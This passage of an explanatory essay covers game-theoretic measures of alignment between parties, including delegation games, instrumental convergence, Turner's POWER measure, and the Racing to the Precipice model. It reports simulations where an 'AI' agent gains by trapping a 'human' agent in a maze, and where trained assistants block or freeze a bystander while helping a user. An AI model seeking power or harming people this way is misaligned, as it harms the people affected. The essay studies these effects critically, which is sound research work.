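| Both defect | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Hwang and Rey-Bellet list the prisoner's dilemma as a game that is strategically equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. In two-player games of that kind, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what the other player does. The equivalence is exact when defecting brings the same gain whatever the other player does. With the payoffs here, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so a small common-interest part is left over.

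The table shows that in the prisoner's dilemma, on average, B gains 1.5 by defecting instead of cooperating and lowers A's payoff by 3.5. B has no reason to consider A's loss, and A can't avoid it by choosing differently. Because B's choices have large side effects on A, A loses when B gets better at pursuing its own payoff, even though the parties' incentives have no zero-sum part.

Changing the side effects can make the same incentives harmless. Suppose each party receives 0.5 in the nonstrategic part whatever the other does. Both still prefer to defect, by the same margins as before, but mutual defection now gives each 1, while mutual cooperation gives each −0.5. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make its stable outcomes the same as its Pareto optimal ones, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

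These decompositions still depend on the units used for each party's payoffs. Doubling B's payoffs creates a zero-sum part of 0.125 in Hwang and Rey-Bellet's version of the game, although neither party's incentives have changed direction.

### Alignment and capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when people hand their decisions to machines instead of acting for themselves. It calls the people principals and the machines agents. The agents play a game with each other, and the outcome affects the principals.

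In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. If both take the motorway, each gets 3. A car on the beach road can always gain by switching to the motorway, so both end up there. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

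Sourbut and colleagues separately measure four problems that can leave a passenger in a self-driving car worse off. The car may have a different goal from the passenger, such as taking the motorway when the passenger wants the view. It may aim for the right road but miscalculate. Cars may also be unable to coordinate with each other, or have goals that can't all be met.

**Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. They remove the units from both utility functions, measure the distance between the results, and convert it to a scale from 0 (opposite preferences) to 1 (identical preferences). With the method they used in their experiments, this equals

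1 − √((1 − r)/2)

where r is the correlation between the two utility functions. A correlation of 0 therefore gives an alignment of about 0.29, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 0.68.

**Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do, on a scale from 0 for its worst possible response to 1 for its best. If one car is on the beach road, the other gets 6 by taking the motorway or 0 by taking the beach road too. If it takes the motorway three times out of four, it gets 4.5 on average, so its capability in this situation is 0.75.

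**Collective alignment** measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It compares each agent with an imaginary agent that wants only the highest total welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. If two agents' preferences are equally strong, the formula is the same as for individual alignment. The two cars' payoffs have a correlation of 0.15, which gives a collective alignment of 0.35.

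**Collective capability** is how far the agents can get beyond the outcome that their separate choices would lead to. For two cars that respond perfectly to each other, separate choices lead to an average of 3, and the best reachable average is 4. Their collective capability is 0.5 if they manage 3.5, and 1 if they reach 4 by taking turns on the motorway. The measure is the same whether they do this through promises, communication, norms or institutions.

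Sourbut and colleagues define capability by how the agents play and alignment by what they want, so the two measures can vary independently. Making a rival better at responding to others therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at cooperating with them.

They prove that collective alignment limits the gap between ideal welfare, in which every player gets its favourite outcome at once, and the best welfare the players can actually reach:

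ideal welfare − best reachable welfare ≤ K × M × (1 − collective alignment)

M is the average strength of the players' preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. For the two cars, ideal welfare is 6 and the best reachable welfare is 4, a gap of 2. M is about 4.33 and K is 1, so the upper limit on the gap is about 2.83. As collective alignment approaches 1, the gap must shrink to zero. The gap can still be small when collective alignment is low, and players may miss the best outcome even when alignment is high.

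Another of their theorems bounds how far the principals can fall short of the best reachable welfare. The shortfall can come from agents that want the wrong things, respond badly, or fail to cooperate. The bound also includes a term for differences in the units of utility. Even perfectly aligned and capable agents may not achieve the highest total welfare for their principals.

In the doubled prisoner's dilemma, two people, A and B, have the original payoffs. Each has an agent that shares their preferences, but B's agent expresses them in numbers twice as large. If the agents maximise the sum of their utilities, A's agent will cooperate and B's will defect, because 0 + 10 is more than the 3 + 6 from mutual cooperation. A then gets 0 and B gets 5, an average of 2.5, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. This outcome is Pareto optimal because any other would be worse for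 B, but it gives A the lowest possible payoff. Even if each agent is perfectly aligned with the person it represents, whoever sets up the agents still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

To test their results, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step, and recorded the principals' average welfare over all outcomes consistent with the chosen measures. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, where coordination is easy, and collective alignment limited welfare even when everything else was nearly ideal. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became less precise.

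The experiment is better evidence for the mathematics than for how real systems behave. The researchers drew the preferences at random and computed which outcomes were consistent with a given level of capability. No agent learned or negotiated, and real preferences are unlikely to be random.

In further tests on 100 random games, alignment was far easier to infer from limited observations than capability. One can measure alignment by comparing the parties' payoffs in the observed outcomes, but measuring capability also requires knowing what the agents could have achieved and didn't. Agents that have only worked together reveal little about how they would act alone, and vice versa.

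### When nearly identical interests are not enough

Sourbut and colleagues prove that parties with almost the same preferences can still do each other serious harm. Their Lemma 4 describes a series of games in which every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and responds perfectly to the other agent. As the games get larger, collective alignment approaches 1, but so does the share of welfare lost in the only equilibrium.

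The proof uses the traveller's dilemma. In Rong and Halpern's version, an airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage and asks each to name a sum between $2 and $100. If they name the same sum, both receive it. Otherwise, the one who named less receives that sum plus $2, and the other receives the lower sum minus $2.

The travellers' interests are almost identical. Both payments depend on the lower request, and the travellers conflict only over who gets $2 more and who gets $2 less. But if both plan to ask for $100, either can get $101 by asking for $99. The other can then do better by asking for $98, and so on down to $2, where neither can gain by asking for less. Each step slightly benefits the traveller who takes it but reduces the amount on which both payments are based.

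We can compare this with the other two games by applying Sourbut and colleagues' formula to each. The last column gives the average welfare lost in the only equilibrium relative to the best reachable outcome, as a share of the range between the worst and best payoffs.

| Game | Correlation | Collective alignment | Welfare lost in the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 0.08 | 40% |
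| Two cars | 0.15 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Traveller's dilemma, $2 to $100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 97% |

The travellers have by far the most in common and lose by far the most. The correlation is so high because it covers all 9,801 combinations of requests, and in most of them a change in the lower request affects their payoffs much more than the $2 adjustment does. A traveller deciding whether to undercut the other compares only a few of those combinations, and in these the $2 determines which request pays more. Collective alignment has the same weakness because it also averages over outcomes, regardless of which choices lead to them.

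The lemma assumes that each agent responds perfectly to the other and that they have no way to cooperate, so it doesn't predict that people will do this badly. Sourbut and colleagues introduce collective capability as a separate measure for this reason. Rong and Halpern report an experiment by Becker, Carter and Naeve, who asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for the traveller's dilemma. Of the 51 participants, 37 submitted a strategy of $90 or more, and the most common choice was $100. The winning strategy was $97. Only three people chose $2, which did about as badly as any strategy submitted.

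Rong and Halpern suggest that people in such games may foresee that if one of them starts to undercut, the other may do the same, and both may end up much worse off. They define a *perfect cooperative equilibrium* as an outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if the other always made its best response. In the traveller's dilemma, any outcome that gives both players more than $99 qualifies, but the Nash equilibrium doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify.

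Whether a traveller should welcome a more capable partner therefore depends on what the partner gets better at. If both would have asked for $100 and the partner learns to ask for $99, the partner gains $1 and the traveller loses $3. If both learn to undercut as far as possible, each loses $98. A partner who gets better at making and keeping agreements can prevent that loss, even though the travellers' preferences are the same in every case.

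## Why parties with unrelated goals compete

When A and B care about entirely different things, the cosine between their goals is zero, so B's success should not affect A according to the weighted sum. This prediction fails if both need the same means. Suppose A builds temples and B builds observatories, and neither cares what the other builds. Each building takes 5 loads of stone, and the only quarry yields 100 loads a year. If they split the stone equally, A can build ten temples a year. If B gets better at securing stone and takes 70 loads, A can build only six. B would have taken the stone whatever A wanted it for.

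It matters whether B gets better at acquiring stone or at using it. Suppose an observatory now takes only 2.5 loads. If B wants ten observatories and no more, it needs 25 loads and can leave 75 for A, which builds fifteen temples. If B wants as many observatories as possible, it has more reason to compete for each load, because a load now builds twice as many observatories. Satiation therefore reduces competition here, although it turned allies into rivals in the ten-issue example.

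Space, energy, money and freedom of action are useful for nearly any goal, so even parties that want very different things may compete for them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that some means raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

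### Measuring how useful a position is

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, and his colleagues proposed a way to measure how useful a position is to an agent whose goal we don't know. They called the measure POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is the average reward an agent could collect from a given state onward, over many possible goals. A state describes the whole situation, such as where everyone is standing, and a goal is a list of how much reward each state gives. For a state s,

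POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onward, including R(s), if it acted as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away counting for γᵗ of its value. A reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of its value at γ = 0.1, while a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third at γ = 0.99. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward the agent gets just for starting in s. The fraction in front turns the total into an average, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

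The POWER of an agent that looks only one step ahead depends on how many cells it can reach next. If it can reach n cells, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, the best reward averages n/(n + 1). On a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, its POWER is 0.75 in a corner (three options), 0.8 on an edge (four) and about 0.83 in the centre (five). An agent that looks far ahead can eventually reach any cell, so its POWER depends on how long the journeys take. In a large maze, short-sighted agents therefore have high POWER at every junction, while the POWER of far-sighted agents is highest at a few central cells. If several far-sighted agents share the maze, they may all want the same few cells.

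When other parties are present, an agent's POWER also depends on what they do. Stavrianos measures how much each player could get by making its best choice while the others' strategies stay fixed. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one gets 1 if the coins match while the other gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player already gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 0.5 on average, so the sum is 1. Stavrianos proved that in any game whose payoffs add up to a constant, the players' POWER adds up to at least that constant, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. The sum is higher when players make mistakes that others can exploit.

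*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* places such games, where POWER is scarce, at one end of a range and common-interest games, where it isn't, at the other. Parties with unrelated goals fall somewhere between, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### A human agent and an AI agent on a small grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) studied this middle ground with simulated agents. If two agents learn at the same time, they may have several Nash equilibria, in which case POWER has no single value. The study avoided this by having the agents learn one after the other.

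The researchers drew a goal for each agent at random and calculated the best behaviour for a "human" agent while an "AI" agent moved about aimlessly, to represent a world before AI. Then they froze the human agent's behaviour and calculated the AI agent's best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged how well each agent did from every starting position. They used this order because they assumed a powerful AI system would learn so much faster than people that people's behaviour would be effectively fixed by comparison.

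The first experiments used a three-by-three grid. The agents moved at the same time and could share a cell, so there were 81 possible pairs of positions. When both agents always had identical goals, the human agent had more POWER if the AI agent had more options. It had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI agent in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI agent in a corner (0.914). This was because the AI agent could adjust to the human agent's behaviour, while the human agent could not adjust to the AI agent's, so the AI agent's options were worth more to both of them than the human agent's.

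When the agents' goals were independent, so that knowing one told you nothing about the other, the human agent still did better in the centre but now did worse when the AI agent had more options. The AI agent also did better in the centre, and the human agent's position made almost no difference to it. Across the 81 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were uncorrelated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

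The −0.5 describes which positions the agents would favour. It doesn't measure how much the human agent loses by sharing the grid, because two agents could both do well in every position and still have opposite preferences.

Harris and Suo then asked how similar the goals had to be for this conflict to disappear. They gave the agents identical goals in some draws and independent goals in the rest, so the share of identical draws equalled the goal correlation. As this share increased, the POWER correlation rose from −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a goal correlation of about 0.2, when the agents had identical goals in about one draw out of five. The researchers warn that the shape of this curve depends strongly on how they mixed the goals, so 0.2 isn't a general threshold for safe coexistence.

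### Why more options for one agent cost the other

A smaller example shows where the human agent's loss comes from. Suppose A and B are neighbours who each plant one side of a shared garden. A can plant one of two crops. Each combination of crops gives each neighbour a random payoff between 0 and 1. If B has only one crop, A picks the better of two payoffs and gets 0.67 on average.

Now suppose B acquires a second crop. A, like the human agent, expects B to choose at random, so it plants the crop with the higher average payoff. B sees this and chooses the crop that is best for B. If B's payoffs are independent of A's, B's choice is no better for A than a random one, and A's average falls to 0.62. If their payoffs are identical, B chooses what A would have chosen, and A's average rises to 0.78. With a mixture like Harris and Suo's, A breaks even when the payoffs are identical in 30 per cent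 of cases.

| | A's average when B has one crop | B has two, and A expects a random choice | B has two, and A foresees B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Identical payoffs | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The last column greatly affects how we should read the experiments. If A knows how B will respond to each crop, A still chooses between two random payoffs and loses nothing when B gains an option. If there is also any chance that their payoffs are identical, B's second crop raises A's expected payoff. In this example, A loses only because it doesn't adapt to B. The human agent on the grid can't adapt either, so part of the conflict there, and part of the 0.2, may have the same cause.

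The neighbours also differ from the builders of temples and observatories, because each neighbour cares about what grows on both sides of the garden. On the grid, too, each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every *pair* of positions, so when the AI agent moves one cell, the human agent faces a completely new set of rewards, even though nothing blocks its way. The agents' goals are independent, but they aren't unrelated in the sense that each agent cares only about its own position.

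If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither agent could have affected the other, and the correlation between their POWER would have been exactly zero. The correlation of −0.5 is therefore evidence about parties that both care about the state of the whole world but want different things from it. It is weak evidence about competition for scarce resources, since nothing on this grid can run out.

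### Blocking the corridor

In a second set of experiments, Harris and Suo tested the effect of scarce space. They put agents with independent goals in a maze with 31 open cells. In some runs the agents could share a cell, as before, and in others they couldn't, so one could block the other's path. Harris and Suo ran both versions with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), and measured the correlation between the agents' POWER each time.

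| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents could share cells, the human agent had less POWER if the AI agent stood at a junction. In one pair of positions, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent in a corridor and 0.653 with it at a junction. The reasoning from the garden gives almost the same figures. If the human agent has four options and looks only one step ahead, it should get about 0.67 when the AI agent has three options and about 0.65 when the AI agent has four. If the human agent could foresee the AI agent's response, it would get 0.8 in both cases.

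The ban on sharing cells reversed the order of these two positions. In the corridor cell, the AI agent was right next to the human agent and now blocked one of its moves. The human agent's POWER fell to 0.640, compared with 0.651 when the AI agent stood at the junction. Being next to each other was bad for both agents, so they had a common interest in keeping their distance, which made the correlation less negative.

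The same ban made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the right spot can trap the other inside. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in that corridor and the AI agent was two steps from being able to trap it. The human agent's POWER was low in those positions. Because each agent's reward depends on both positions, an AI agent that controls where the human agent can go has more control over its own reward. Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9, though they didn't publish those runs.

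A physical conflict over space can therefore bring parties' interests closer together or push them further apart, depending on how far ahead they look. A human agent that could learn might stay out of the corridor to avoid being trapped. But it would then give up any rewards there, so adapting would not remove the harm the way it does in the garden.

The evidence for this is thin. The four coefficients come from a single maze, and Harris and Suo present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They describe the results as existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples, and point out that real rewards are sparser than the uniform random ones they used. The setup makes the AI agent dominant, because it learns last and knows exactly how the human agent will behave. The agents can't make anything, negotiate or trade. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the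 code as a toolkit called POWERplay, so other researchers can change these assumptions and test which results still hold.

### Useful means and pursued means

POWER measures how useful a position would be on average over many goals, so it doesn't show whether an agent with one particular goal will try to get there. An AI agent whose best reward lies at the far end of the maze has no reason to wait by the corridor, however high its POWER would be there.

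Bostrom claims that certain means would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and that many agents are likely to pursue those means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that support for the first claim doesn't establish the second. Money would help almost anyone do almost anything, yet many people turn down a better-paid job because of what they would have to give up for it. To predict whether a party will take what others need, we also have to know how much it minds the consequences for them.

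*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that this often doesn't tell us which option an agent will choose. Suppose a party can have either a quarry or a fleet, and can't exchange one for the other. A builder would take the quarry and an explorer the fleet, so we can't say which gives more power for goals in general. The paper argues that the claim tells us more about what an agent will do when the agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A party that could have the quarry, the fleet and everything else would give up very little by taking them all, whatever it wanted.

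Turner has since argued on his website that it is a mistake to think of reward as an incentive that a trained AI system pursues. He says reward is part of the process that shapes the system's behaviour, and the resulting system may pursue something else. The agents in the maze pursue reward because Harris and Suo calculated the behaviour that collects the most of it, but systems that learn by trial and error could behave differently.

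### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how trained systems affect a party whose goals they neither share nor oppose. Each simulated world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and contains a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that learns to help the user. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal cell, collect a reward and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant gets nothing for helping or harming the bystander.

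The researchers measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much its actions influence the state of the environment three steps later. If each of four equally likely actions leads to a different state, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, empowerment is zero, because the bystander's choice makes no difference. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander ends up with less empowerment than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

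Yang and colleagues gave the assistant one of two objectives. It either maximised the user's empowerment or tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They tested four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each and counted how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
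| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused some of the harm by getting in the bystander's way. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and stayed in the gap. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box, and the assistant never moved the box, because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

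The objective mattered a lot for assistants that could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to help with an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze it. More abilities didn't always make an assistant more harmful. When the objective was the user's empowerment, assistants that could move any box harmed the bystander in fewer layouts than those that could move only the boxes next to them.

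The researchers counted any loss of empowerment, however small, in these percentages. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would therefore disempower it in about half of the layouts. Only the 96 per cent figure is far above that level, and at 27 or 31 per cent the bystander was no worse off in most layouts. The experiment shows that an assistant can do harm without having an opposed goal, but it gives little evidence that such harm is the normal result. Like Harris and Suo's human agent, the bystander never learns to respond.

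Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and didn't change it significantly in the others, but the user collected significantly less reward. Someone has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that shared rules are also needed, because agents that are each well aligned can still cause harm together when they draw on finite resources.

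### When the other party produces something

On all these grids, another party can get in the way or stay out of it, but can't produce anything that others want. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world where parties can produce things for each other. Five apple farmers and five banana farmers pick fruit, eat it and offer to trade it. An apple farmer always succeeds in harvesting a ripe apple tree but has only a 5 per cent chance per step of getting fruit from a banana tree. It gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For banana farmers, the harvest chances and rewards are reversed.

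The agents learned to trade from scratch. When an apple farmer and a banana farmer swap one apple for one banana, each gains 7. An apple farmer therefore has good reason to want capable banana farmers, although it gets nothing from what they eat. It has less reason to welcome a more capable apple farmer, who picks from the same trees and competes for the same customers. A tree takes 50 steps to grow new fruit, so an apple that one farmer picks is lost to the others for a while.

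The trading rules made exchange much easier for the agents. As soon as two nearby agents made compatible offers, the program swapped their fruit, so neither could take the other's fruit without giving any in return. When Johanson and colleagues tried simpler mechanisms, such as dropping fruit or handing it over, the agents didn't learn to trade sensibly. The experiments also came before Harris and Suo's and focused on production, prices and trade, so they don't show how much exchange would reduce the conflict on the grid.

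More recent simulations let agents choose between producing, trading and fighting. In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), agents run by language models need food and land to survive, and decide each day whether to farm, trade or attack someone. The agents in *Human Values Matter* (2026) work in factories, give each other gifts and sometimes attack each other. The study classifies an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the food to survive, and as power-seeking if it already has enough to live on. The victim loses as much in either case, but a better harvest would remove only the hungry attacker's motive.

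## When a rival's gain is itself counted as a loss

So far, A has lost from B's success only when B changed something A cared about or took something A needed. But A may also mind the mere fact that B has gained. The simplest way to include this is to subtract part of B's gain:

A's utility = A's gain − k × B's gain

The number k measures how much A minds each unit B gains. Suppose a trade brings A 3 units and B 5. If k is 0.4, A values the trade at 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. At 0.6, the trade is worth nothing to A, and above 0.6 A refuses it, giving up 3 units to prevent B from getting 5. If k is 1 for both parties, each cares only about the gap between them, so every game they play is zero-sum. A negative k means that A is pleased when B does well.

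This term counteracts the stake that shared goals create. In the ten-issue example, A gained 8 when B gained 10. If k is 0.3, A's benefit falls to 5, and if k is above 0.8, A would rather B failed, even though they agree on nine of the ten issues. As with stakes, both gains have to be measured in the same unit, such as money.

### Rank, power and dislike

A may want to rank above B for its own sake. Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others. Examples are the title of Master Slayer in Castle Panic and owning the tallest tower in town. If A and B each add ten metres to their towers, both have paid for the work but their ranking is unchanged. Rank also depends on how much each had to begin with, which the formula leaves out. If A has 100 units and B has 50, a trade worth 3 to A and 5 to B leaves A far ahead. If B starts with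 99 instead, the same trade puts B ahead, 104 to 103.

A may instead worry about what B will do with its gains. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the two will fight later, and that if they do, A will lose 3 units for each unit B gains now. A's expected loss is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per unit B gains, so k is 0.6 even if A bears B no ill will and doesn't care about rank. If a treaty halves the chance of a fight, k falls to 0.3 and A values the trade at 1.5. This concern is instrumental, so it should disappear if B can't use its gains against A.

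Finally, A may simply dislike B. A treaty won't help then, because A minds anything that benefits B, even a clinic that could never threaten anyone.

We can tell these motives apart by changing what B gains or who gains it. A party that fears coercion should accept B's clinic but object if a third party, C, acquires tanks. A party that dislikes B should object to B's clinic and may not mind C's tanks. A party that wants the tallest tower should object to anyone building a taller one, but not to clinics or tanks.

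Such concerns are common among people. Lehmann (2001), in *The impact of altruism and envy on competitive behavior and satisfaction*, found in a sample of 200 that satisfaction depended heavily on the other party's results, especially on relative payoffs. This result supports including B's gain in A's utility, but it doesn't identify the motive.

### The dispute over relative gains between states

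Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how large k is for states. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a university teacher's essay, describes the debate as students still learn it. In that account, liberals hold that states pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever benefits them overall, while realists reply that states pursue relative gains, meaning whatever benefits them more than their potential rivals.

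Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Anarchy here means that there is no authority above states to make them keep their promises. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's view that states are therefore "defensive positionalists", which try above all to stop others from gaining on them in capability. A state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains would be large. Grieco argues that states act this way because they fear coercion, and their security ultimately depends on their relative capability.

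Grieco also gave a formula, which differs slightly from the one above:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's, so k now multiplies the gap between them. In the trade worth 3 and 5, the gap is 2, and the state refuses only if k exceeds 1.5. A k of 1.5 in Grieco's formula is equivalent to a k of 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6 in the simpler one. However large Grieco's k is, the equivalent k in the simpler formula stays below 1. A state that follows Grieco's formula therefore never refuses a deal that gives both sides the same gain, but a party with a k above 1 in the simpler formula does.

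Lieshout objected that the formula doesn't match Grieco's own description of how states behave. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, the description implies that it should refuse, because the partner gains more. But with a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. The description fits the formula only if k is so large that even a tiny gap outweighs any gain. Few liberals would need to deny that k is above zero, but whether relative gains block cooperation depends on how large it is.

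Lieshout's other main objection is that a state's gain from an alliance should be measured from what would happen without the alliance, not from how things stand today. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gets far more out of it, because the alternative is destruction. Conversely, a state has no reason to accept a deal that leaves it worse off just because its partner would lose even more.

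### How much the number of states matters

Duncan Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when there are only two states. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. With the usual payoffs, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating, and both players gain 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If both have a k of 0.5 in the simpler formula, the gain from defecting against a cooperator rises to 3.5 and the gain from mutual cooperation falls to 1. At a k of 1, mutual cooperation is no better for either player than mutual defection.

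However, Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the concern matters much less if the original situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each get 4 if both maintain a sea wall and 2 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Neither has any reason to neglect the wall while the other maintains it, because 4 is more than 3. This remains true until k exceeds 0.25, when neglecting the wall becomes the better choice and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

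Snidal also argued that the effect shrinks further with more than two competitors. In a simple version of the idea, which is not Snidal's own model, a state compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. With two states, it refuses the trade worth 3 and 5 if k exceeds 0.6. If a third state gains nothing, the others' average gain is only 2.5, so k has to exceed 1.2. With eleven states, the average is 0.5 and k has to exceed 6. A state that refuses the trade may also fall behind two others if its partner makes the same deal with someone else.

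This depends on what the outsiders get. A project description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, objects that Snidal modelled only two states cooperating with each other while others stand outside. It claims that the conclusion is wrong for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. In the simple version above, if A's contribution to a public good brings A a net 3 and every other state 5, the others' average gain is 5 however many there are, and A still refuses once k exceeds 0.6.

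Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, raised a different objection, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that new states now form when old ones break up, as the Soviet Union did. Suppose A and B each have 100 units, and B splits into two states with 50 each. If A gains 3 by trading with one of them and that state gains 5, A has grown by 3 per cent and its partner by 10 per cent. The average growth of the two new states is 5 per cent, so A's limit is 0.6, as it was before the split.

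Percentages may not be the right measure, though. A state that grows from 2 units to 3 has grown by half but still poses no threat to a state with 100. Lieshout argued that such differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in what they gain. If A fears coercion, it should care about how much a partner's gain adds to the danger, which neither the percentage nor the number of units measures directly.

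In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that the relative-gains effect shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco.

Snidal had allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states matter most. The United States and China are therefore a hard case for the view that having many states solves the problem, since each may compare itself only with the other, even though there are nearly 200 states in the world. Open University teaching material on the subject uses them as its example. Each might sacrifice economic growth if it looked only at its relative gains, or give up profitable trade because it feared that the other would become stronger militarily.

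### A race that rewards cutting corners

When rivals race to build something dangerous, counting each other's success as a loss can harm them both. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7, which scores 0.2.

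The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI system works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. Each team's payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The team builds a successful AI system | 1 |
| Another team builds a successful AI system | 1 − e |
| The winning team causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written e, is 0 when a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 when it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

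A team's stake in a rival's success, as defined earlier, is 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team whose stake would otherwise be 0.8, but which also minds its rival's gain with a k of 0.3, gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 when the rival succeeds, so its enmity is 0.5. But enmity doesn't require ill will. A company that wants only the profit from its own product, and gets nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, has an enmity of 1 even if it wishes its rival well.

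Suppose two teams compete, μ is 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose the same safety level, each has an even chance of winning. A team that then cuts its safety by 0.01 becomes about 1 percentage point more likely to win. Winning instead of its rival is worth the safety level times e, because who wins matters only if the system works. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster 1 percentage point more likely. At e = 1, a team gains by cutting safety as long as the safety level is above 0.5, so both teams go down to 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. At e = 0.5, winning is worth half as much, so neither team gains by cutting safety and both take full precautions. In general, the two teams' safety level is μ/(2e), or 1 if that is more than 1.

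Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability. With two teams, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a limit of 1, where e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take more risks.

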